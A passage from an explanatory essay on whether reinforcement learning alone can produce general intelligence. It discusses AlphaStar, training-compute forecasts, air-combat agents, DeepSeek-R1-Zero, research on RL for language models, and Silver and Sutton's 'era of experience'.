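The clearest examples involved buildings. The position of a single building hardly affects the result of a game, but the overall layout determines whether a player's units can get out and the enemy's can get in. In one game AlphaStar, playing Terran, trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran players can lift factories off the ground to let units pass, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead, then began rebuilding it before the units had left. Readers who looked up the replay found that it came from an agent partway through training, so the final version may have stopped making this mistake.

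Another reader described a similar failure at the entrance to the base, where Terran players build a wall of supply depots, which they raise to keep the enemy out. AlphaStar had learned to put depots there and to raise them when attacked, but it left gaps in the wall and raised the depots after the enemy had run through. It had apparently learned actions that tend to accompany winning without learning why they help.

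The essay also described how one weakness spread through the league. Playing Zerg well requires a lot of scouting and adapting, which the agents did badly, so the Zerg agents settled on early attacks. As a result, the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game, and human Zerg players gave them more trouble than other opponents did. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones may have a similar origin.

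Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that causal reasoning is just another type of computation and training could eventually find it. AlphaGo Zero's policy network already played strong Go without any search, and he asked whether its critics really thought it did no causal reasoning. He thought the big questions were practical ones about how large a model would need to be and whether developers could train it by copying people, since RL would take a long time to find the computation. AlphaStar's policy had about 80 million parameters, and his best guess was that competing with a human would take between a trillion and a quadrillion, or 12,500 to 12.5 million times as many.

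The replays could not settle this. A blunder shows that an agent has no good rule for the situation, but a larger network or more practice might have supplied one. A good move could come from habit or reasoning. Richens and colleagues proved that capable agents contain a model of their world, but this doesn't help much because the proof concerns agents that can pursue many goals, and AlphaStar mainly pursued one. Nicholas, who summarised the exchange for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with Christiano in principle and wanted better tools for looking inside such networks to see how they choose a strategy.

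The essay had suggested that DeepMind was giving up on beating the very best players while presenting the result as a victory. A newer AlphaStar soon beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, by four games to one, and orthonormal withdrew the claim. The essay's other criticisms held up better. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Serral also played without his usual equipment. A reader pointed out that a streamer at the same event, under the same handicap, had won seven games out of ten and seemed to understand how the program played by the end.

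### Fast hands or good decisions

Speed makes it harder to judge how good AlphaStar's decisions were. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined the December 2018 matches for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. In its second game against the professional MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. Over the busiest five seconds, their rates were 495 and 615.

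These figures make AlphaStar look slower, but it reached its top speed in battle, while giving precise orders to individual units. MaNa reached his early in the game, when he was flicking between his workers and his main building without giving either any new orders.

Korzekwa went through 15 more games between professionals to find out how fast people act in combat. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute for five seconds outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. He could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 on combat orders alone. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat 14 times. It never beat MaNa with a combat peak much below 500, while one professional won a game with a peak of only 215.

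Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, although he had to judge by eye which moments counted as combat. This early version also did not have to move a camera, so its 10–0 record is poor evidence of strategic skill.

The later ladder games are better evidence. In the replays that players believed to be AlphaStar's, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than about 380 actions per minute, all outside combat. He estimated that this slower version won most of its games against Grandmasters. It also did things that skilled people almost never do, such as walling itself into its own base, crowding its units into a dangerous bottleneck and sticking with a failing plan. Its decisions were evidently still good enough for the top league. Some of its success still came from execution, since a program can do routine tasks, such as building the next unit, more reliably than a person.

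Korzekwa thought this could mean either that AI can plan ahead, balance priorities and devise tactics that work, or that some tasks that seem to require those abilities do not require them, at least at a high level. The second possibility is a problem for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which relies on environments being so demanding that an agent must become intelligent to succeed. StarCraft II is less demanding than it looks if a player can reach the top league with good habits and little planning.

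The AI researcher François Chollet was more skeptical. In his view, any problem becomes pattern recognition once the training data covers the possible situations densely enough, and a system needs intelligence when the data is sparse. A win at StarCraft or Dota would then show only that the agent had trained on enough games. This goes too far, since before AlphaStar it was far from obvious that a network could play StarCraft at this level without searching ahead. But Chollet's distinction is useful for judging whether success in a game will transfer to other tasks. An agent that needs dense coverage will do well at tasks it can practice extensively, but may fail when practice is limited.

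### What hindsight says about the predictions

Korzekwa surveyed friends and colleagues about the 2018 matches and got 20 usable replies. The median respondent expected that within two years an agent would play from the pixels on the screen, at human speed, and be clearly better than the best human players. The median respondent to a 2016 expert survey gave even odds that by 2021 an agent playing from video would beat top players at least half the time. As of December 2026, no published agent appears to meet either description. This is weak evidence about how hard the task is, because few teams with enough computing power have attempted it since AlphaStar.

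In the discussion of the essay, orthonormal's larger prediction was that general causal reasoning would need a new architecture, whatever the mix of imitation and RL. In a later review, orthonormal extended the criticism to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which also seemed to lack a causal model.

This now looks wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of AI forecasts, finds no paradigm shift since 2020. The largest change it identifies came in 2024, when developers let models compute for longer before answering. When the review appeared, AI systems were close to handling tasks that take a person a day, and the best can now handle longer ones in software. A system probably could not complete a day's programming without working out what causes a fault.

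Christiano's questions turned out to be the right ones, since much of the progress came from larger models that first learned by copying people. This progress doesn't show that RL alone is enough, because the systems that now reason well all began with human text, and Christiano himself expected RL to be a slow way to find such reasoning. The essay's narrower claim, that trial and error without human data would take too many resources, is still untested at the scale of these models.

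Nicholas also thought that progress on games was becoming less correlated with progress towards AGI, because AlphaStar's main innovation was a league that seemed specific to StarCraft. He wanted more work on learning in the real world, where tasks are harder to simulate. He was right that the league would not become a general recipe, since the Stratego and Generals.io agents reached superhuman play without a league.

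### From game results to forecasts

Forecasters can use computing power to compare game agents with other AI. OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a 2019 addendum put the doubling time before 2012 at two years.

Readers soon tried to add AlphaStar to the trend. In January 2019 one of them multiplied 600 agents by 16 TPUs each, allowed for the league's gradual growth, and got 28,000 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,800, so the trend seemed to be continuing. But the 600 agents probably included frozen copies, which use no computing power for learning. DeepMind's figures for the later version come to about 7,100 petaflop/s-days at the reader's assumed speed per TPU, so a forecast based on the first estimate would have started perhaps four times too high.

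A trend in computing power gives a date for AGI only if somebody also estimates how much AGI will need. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in 1988 and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the cost of training such a system as well as the cost of running it. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) For a neural network the estimate is

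training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second (a second of experience at human speed). Cotra's central estimate was about 10¹⁶ operations. P is the number of parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴, within the range that Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had guessed. The constants K and α describe how much more feedback a larger network needs.

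AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of the effective horizon length, H, as the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before it is clear with a given level of confidence whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets useful feedback almost at once, but an agent that learns only from the results of StarCraft games may have to finish one or more full games before the results show whether a change helped.

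Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Suppose F is 10¹⁶ and the model needs 10¹⁵ rounds of feedback, a number chosen here for easy arithmetic:

| Time until feedback | H in seconds | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 | 10³¹ operations |
| A ten-minute game | 600 | 6 × 10³³ |
| One year | 31.5 million | 3 × 10³⁸ |

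The first and last rows are close to the ends of Cotra's own range of median estimates, which ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ depending on the horizon.

Waiting a year for feedback takes about 52,600 times as long as waiting for a ten-minute game to end. If an agent needs a million trials and can run 10,000 at once, it can finish the games in about 17 hours, but year-long trials would take a century and require 10,000 companies or armies for it to practise on.

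A simulator that gets through a year in ten minutes would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation, because the formula counts every second the agent experiences, simulated or real. An agent that thought at the same rate throughout the simulated year would still do 52,600 times as much work for each result. It could avoid most of this work by making decisions, say, once a week instead of several times a second. The simulator would also have to predict the year accurately, which is easy to check in StarCraft and very hard to check for an economy or a war.

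Long tasks do not always have long horizons. Cotra's example is a customer service call, which may last several minutes. A model can learn to write sensible English from feedback on each word, and the right reply often depends only on the last thing the customer said. Programming also offers quick feedback, since code can be run and tested. But Cotra also suggests that natural selection shaped some human abilities over generations lasting many years, so training a machine to have them might require equally slow feedback. Several readers of a draft thought the average horizon could still be short if a model learned mostly by predicting text and needed only a little practice on the long task at the end.

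*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* accepts that the number of rounds of feedback probably grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but questions whether to multiply by the length of each round as well. The weaker claim that distance to the goal makes training harder has better support. *Horizon Generalization*, a study from Microsoft Research, kept the rules and reasoning of a task the same and changed only the number of steps to the goal. Models that learned the short versions well failed on the long ones, and shortening the horizon helped but adding computation did not.

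Cotra's forecast put AGI around the 2050s, which now seems much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the horizon had little to do with the error. The report assumed that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved faster than expected. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

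At 3.6-fold growth a year, a 52,600-fold increase in the computation required delays the forecast by only about eight and a half years, and at 10.7-fold growth by a little over four and a half. Astral Codex Ten also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, since people can split most long projects into shorter pieces. But where nobody can build a good simulator or find an earlier signal of success, an agent that learns from results still has to wait for them, however fast its chips are.

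### From simulated combat to real aircraft

Real wars offer few results to learn from, and no one can run them for practice. Military researchers have had the most success with air combat, where an engagement lasts minutes and engineers understand the physics well enough to simulate it.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one fights at close range, using only guns. The winner, an agent trained with RL by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

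The conditions suited the program. It knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real pilot has to judge by eye and from instruments. It also used head-on gun attacks that American pilots may not practise because of the risk of collision. Five fights with one person are a small sample. The second-placed entry, from Lockheed Martin, learned from more than a win/loss reward, because the team had used reward shaping to build in expert knowledge of air combat.

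DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that other software can fly it. Machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout, and DARPA reported that they never had to take over during the dogfights.

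This is good evidence that flying skills learned in a simulator can carry over to a real aircraft. But the transfer took a lot of work. The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights, so there is no public result from real flights to compare with the 5–0 result.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in longer-range exercises. On the third flight, the opponent was a real aircraft instead of a simulated one. Centaur manoeuvred the plane and told the pilot when to fire. Again, the companies showed that the agent could perform these tasks in flight but published no results that would allow a comparison with human pilots.

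Results are weaker for commanding a force, which is closer to what people usually mean by strategy. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who train agents for a simple wargame on a grid of hexagons, wrote in 2024 that RL had yet to match people at the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulations. To address this, they divided the problem into levels so that each agent makes smaller decisions over a shorter horizon. Even a superhuman score in such a game would show only that the agent had mastered the designers' assumptions about how units move, fight and give up. Engineers can check a flight model against a real F-16, but there is no comparable test for a model of how an enemy government will respond.

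US Army researchers adapted StarCraft II into a military testbed that represents a ground battle. Also in 2024, they compared RL-trained agents with a language model given written descriptions of the mission and of military doctrine. They reported that the language model produced sound plans faster, and that a commander could revise its plans by telling it what to change.

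## Language models: reinforcement learning on top of human text

Developers of the strongest AI systems of 2026 pretrain a language model on vast amounts of mostly human text, then train it further with RL. This approach is the main alternative to pursuing general intelligence through RL alone. The resulting systems can write software, solve hard mathematical problems and hold conversations, a range that no agent trained by RL alone has approached. Researchers disagree about how much of that ability the RL stage adds.

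### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reward without worked solutions

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how well a language model could learn to reason from reward, without human examples of reasoning. To make R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

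The model practised on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. A program graded each answer by comparing the result with the correct one or by running the code on test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and result between the right markers. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a simplified form of PPO. PPO needs a value function to judge whether a result was better than expected, and for a language model this usually means training a second large network. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question:

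1. The current model writes 16 answers to one question.
2. The marking program gives each answer a reward. Suppose four are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.
4. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with PPO's clipping to limit the change. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer shares that answer's advantage.
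5. A KL penalty with a small weight, 0.001, holds the model near a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps.

If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage rises to 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question.

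R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions answered 16 times, or about 5.3 million answers in all. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, its success rate on a single try rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Choosing the most common of several answers raised the rate to 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

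R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more fine-tuning, and rewards from models trained to predict which answers people prefer. It also rewarded the model for using a single language, which slightly lowered performance. The human examples mainly made R1's reasoning easier to follow, whereas AlphaStar needed human examples to play well.

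DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's training as "pure reinforcement learning", but it is RL alone only in the weakest of the four senses set out earlier. Before RL began, the model could already read the questions, write mathematics and solve nearly one in six AIME problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider it nearly impossible for RL to find rewards in language from scratch, because there are too many possible answers to search. They add that pretraining can also confine the search, because answers unlike the model's usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

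### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue and colleagues asked whether RL lets a model solve problems that were previously beyond it. A single try cannot answer this, since a model that fails once might succeed on the next attempt. They therefore used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If its chance of success on each try is p, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

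A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) has that 1 per cent chance on each of ten problems, and after RL it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. On average, the share of problems it solves in one try rises from 1 to 60 per cent, while the share it solves at least once in 256 tries falls from about 92 to 60 per cent.

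Tests on real models showed a milder version of this pattern. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Six algorithms, including PPO, produced scores between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent over 256 tries. A different RL-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME with many tries. The base model solved the same 19 and four more.

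Lucky guesses complicate the AIME comparison, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working behind the rarest successes and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to most of those problems. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

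Pass@k can also show an improvement. A model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's worked answers, beat its base model at every number of tries. Distillation gave the model solutions it would not have written, whereas RL could use only solutions the model wrote itself. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found a similar imbalance across several models, with more questions losing a verified solution after RL than gaining one.

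### The reply from longer training

Most of these experiments were short. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and used eight answers per question. NVIDIA researchers argued in a 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged RL) that longer training does expand the set of problems a model can solve.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run. The company trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems, using 16,000 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on 32 GPUs. Long runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too alike for GRPO to compare. NVIDIA therefore made it easier for unlikely tokens to gain probability, discarded questions that the model always or never solved, and periodically updated the reference model for the KL penalty. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. However,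 these scores cannot show whether RL enabled the model to solve problems that it previously could not solve even with many attempts. The model had also already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

*BroRL* (2025) reports that even prolonged training reached a plateau after about 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 answers per question raised the average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02, but progress resumed when the researchers increased the number of answers to 512. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, helps explain this. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 16 answers include a success about 1.6 per cent of the time, and 512 answers do so about 40 per cent of the time.

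*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the results on RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the model's answers. It proposes that early training concentrates on solutions that already succeed, which may narrow the range of problems the model can solve, while prolonged training explores more and can widen that range. If so, Yue's results would be accurate for short training runs but would not reliably predict the results of long ones.

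*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also defends RL, by questioning the contrast between sharpening and learning. It argues that RL improves simple skills that a model can already practise, and that the model can then combine them in ways it could not before. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It would complete the solution about once in 70,000 tries, so it would almost certainly fail in 256. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 98 per cent, the model succeeds 36 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but in practice it can now solve a new problem.

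This argument seems right in principle, and games support it, since AlphaZero also combined moves that were available from the beginning. It also shows that "new ability" depends on how many tries count as a fair test, because random typing would solve everything with enough tries. Several studies in 2026 tested more closely whether RL on language models builds many such combinations in practice.

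### What the studies of 2026 found

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Each model tried every problem eight times under a length limit. Yang divided the gain in single-try accuracy into three parts: finishing within the limit more often, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong on all eight tries despite finishing each one.

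When limits were tight, most of the change came from models finishing their answers. When the starting models already had enough room to finish, most of it came from models being right more often. The third part, which Yang calls reach, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. This low figure is notable because eight tries is a lenient test for new abilities. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try fails all eight about 92 per cent of the time. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent held up.

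The comparison included a later version of ProRL. At its training limit, all of its gain on physics came from finishing more answers. This weakens the case that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, especially since this model had trained on science problems as well as mathematics, unlike most of the others. However, all 20 models started from ones that already reasoned at length, so Yang's results apply less directly to a run like R1-Zero's.

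Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. RL raised its success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The team then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, alone recovered 35 per cent.

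Most of what the RL model needed was therefore already in the base model. But 4 per cent of a typical answer is still about 250 tokens, and each one changes what the model writes next, so this small share can still improve the answer a lot. The mixture kept more variety than the RL model did, and over 256 tries it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with the RL model's 61.4. Some of the narrowing that Yue's team observed seems to be a side effect of current training rather than a necessary result of better reasoning. A larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, also narrowed in *What Broke & Why* (2026). RL raised its score by 2.1 points on one try but lowered it by 3.4 points over 64 tries.

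One remedy is to help the model on problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each model up to 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They took 20 problems near that limit, fine-tuned the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. After three such rounds with five models, the average score over 256 tries was 9.8 points higher than the base models' score, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points.

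This resembles the curriculum that got the Generals.io agent started, except that a teacher's worked solution contains the reasoning the model lacks. The averages do not separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of the reward.

For models up to 32 billion parameters, the evidence favours Yue's view that ordinary RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable. The evidence is weaker for the leading systems, which are larger and get far more RL, and whose base models outsiders usually cannot test. Reliability also matters a great deal, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 tries is of little use unless someone can recognise the right answer, and a long task requires many correct steps in a row.

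### Self-play on self-made problems

R1-Zero still needed people to supply questions and correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes that need by having one language model invent programming tasks and then solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double every number in a list and reverse the order, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 6, 4, 2.

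To propose a task, the model sees some earlier examples and writes a new program and input. A computer runs the program, rejects it if it is invalid, unsafe or gives inconsistent results, and records the output. The triple can then supply three kinds of puzzle:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce the output.
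- **Induction:** write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

The model earns a reward for solving a puzzle correctly and another for proposing a puzzle that it solves only some of the time, which discourages trivial and impossible puzzles. This is close to self-play in Go, except that the computer running the programs takes the place of the game's rules.

The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* refers to the training questions. The published algorithm starts with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from human text what a program looks like, what people use programs for and how to explain a calculation in steps. A model with random parameters would write strings of symbols that do not run, so it would have no puzzles to learn from. *Absolute Zero* therefore shows that a model can generate its own practice material once it knows a programming language, but not that it could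 learn the language this way. The method also needs a computer to check every answer, and no comparable check exists for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

### How much one reward can teach

In a 2016 talk, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict raw data was the cake, learning from human labels was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. He based the comparison on how much feedback each method gives a system. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar argument to language models, warning that RL supplies far less information per hour of computing than pretraining does.

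If an agent succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded supplies on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Learning whether an attempt succeeded or failed provides at most one bit of information, when both outcomes are equally likely. It provides about 0.08 bits on average for a task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, and none for an impossible task. In pretraining, the model learns the correct next token at every position. That token provides one bit if the model had given it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the model had given it a probability of one in a thousand.

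If each token of text supplies one bit, 10,000 tokens supply about 10,000 bits, while a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receives one mark for correctness gets at most one bit. By this measure, all the marks for correctness that R1-Zero received in training total at most about 670 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026), a model learned to diagnose faults in AI training runs faster from worked examples than from RL. After 1,200 worked examples, it scored 0.785 out of 1 on the hard tasks. After 15 steps of GRPO, an RL algorithm, alone, it scored 0.314, barely above its starting score of 0.311. Fifteen steps is a very short run, so the result does not rule out that RL alone would work with more training. Adding RL after the worked examples brought only modest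 gains.

But the number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Much of what a model learns from text concerns spelling, names and phrasing, while the score for a solution concerns exactly what the developer wants. If the base model already has the necessary knowledge, as Zhang's experiment suggests, a small amount of information may be enough to bring it out. Game agents can also learn a great deal from scratch using sparse results. The Stratego agent Ataraxos became superhuman using the results of 163 million games, which hold at most about 32 megabytes of information when recorded as wins, draws and losses.

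Ataraxos needed that many games, however, and a fast simulator made it practical to play them. An agent that had to learn English, chemistry and contract law from final marks would need a comparable supply of tests in every subject. It could learn more from what it observed along the way, as Silver and colleagues proposed, but it would then be learning from prediction as well as reward. The information argument is much stronger against RL from scratch in a broad world than against RL on a pretrained model.

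### What scaling up RL achieved

Putting more computing power into RL seems to have achieved a lot between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that RL is more than a minor addition to pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (Transformer, 2025) reports an estimate that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. Developers were short of chips for larger pretraining runs and had found more efficient ways to use computation to improve performance.

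In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length.

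Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about the time reasoning models arrived. This is good evidence against the view that RL can add only a little, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL, because developers also began to let models compute for longer before answering. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. RL training had not focused on these conditions, so the gains may have been mostly in the kinds of task that models practised.

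Some of the growth could happen only once. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 used almost as much computation for RL as for pretraining. While RL is a small part of the budget, a developer can increase it tenfold at modest cost, but once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase requires a much larger budget. The commenter calculated that if the boost from RL ended there, it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

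### Pretraining speeds up again

Pretraining has since started to improve quickly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent internal model. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the average uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely choices with GPT-3.5 to 2.1 with the recent model. OpenAI's graph shows a steep acceleration in 2026, and Mowshowitz says the renewed improvement began with GPT-5.3.

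Pachocki concludes that pretraining creates a model's capabilities, while RL, fine-tuning and prompting bring them out, which counts against the thesis that RL alone is enough. He reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began to appear once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Several companies founded in 2026 are betting that systems trained this way cannot discover things beyond human knowledge.

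OpenAI's measurements support a large role for pretraining in the recent advances, but they don't establish so clean a division between what pretraining and RL contribute. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, and the flat stretch of the graph from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is an example. OpenAI has not published a comparison in which models with different losses receive the same RL. Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI tested on a small amount of data.

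OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. If that happens, a company that gives up human text will be competing with a method that is improving faster than it was when the StarCraft and Dota agents appeared.

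## The 2026 companies betting on experience instead of human data

Two companies that launched in 2026 plan to train AI without human text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Richard Sutton, one of his co-authors on *Reward is enough*, started Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. They expect agents that learn from their own experience to discover things that models trained on human writing cannot. Silver and Sutton explained their reasoning in a 2025 essay, which allows more use of human data than Silver's company does.

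### What the "era of experience" asks of agents

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe an "era of simulation", when agents such as AlphaZero and AlphaStar mastered games with clear scores, and an "era of human data", when language models learned a far wider range of tasks from text. They think the field gained breadth from text but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover things nobody had told it. They expect agents that learn mainly from experience to have both.

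Such an agent would have a continuous stream of experience lasting years, whereas language models mostly handle short exchanges and carry little over from one to the next. A health assistant, for example, would follow a user's sleep, diet and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on what had worked. Agents of this kind would also act on the world directly instead of only exchanging text with people. A science agent might operate a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

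The most important demand in Silver and Sutton's essay is for what they call grounded rewards, which measure what an action led to. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who marks the recipe after only reading it is judging in advance. Silver and Sutton argue that judging in advance limits how good an agent can become, because experts mark down good ideas they don't recognise. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, and a human rater might well have given it a thumbs down, but it later proved to be a key to AlphaGo's victory.

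This is a good argument against training on human ratings, but many language models also train on rewards from a program that checks the answer. Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek's work with such rewards as an early sign of the change they want.

They also want agents to find better ways of thinking than human language and to test inherited beliefs against the world. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. To get past such beliefs, the agent would build a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and correct it whenever a prediction failed.

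### How much human input the essay allows

Silver and Sutton predict agents that learn "predominantly" from experience, which leaves room for some human data. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. Like AlphaStar, it began with human examples, in this case about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more proofs by working with a proof checker.

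People also remain part of the agent's environment. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its owner is part of that experience. Users may set an agent's goals, report how they feel and help correct its reward.

The essay also defines RL broadly, to include any way of adapting behaviour towards a goal through trial and error, even within a single conversation and without changing the network's parameters. On that definition, a pretrained language model that runs its code and fixes it when it fails is already learning from experience. Much of the essay therefore describes a direction that language model developers were already taking.

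Silver and Sutton based their argument partly on the premise that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing" and that most of the useful data would soon be used up. That matched the nearly flat pretraining results OpenAI was getting at the time, but not the steep improvement OpenAI measured in 2026.

### Ineffable Intelligence

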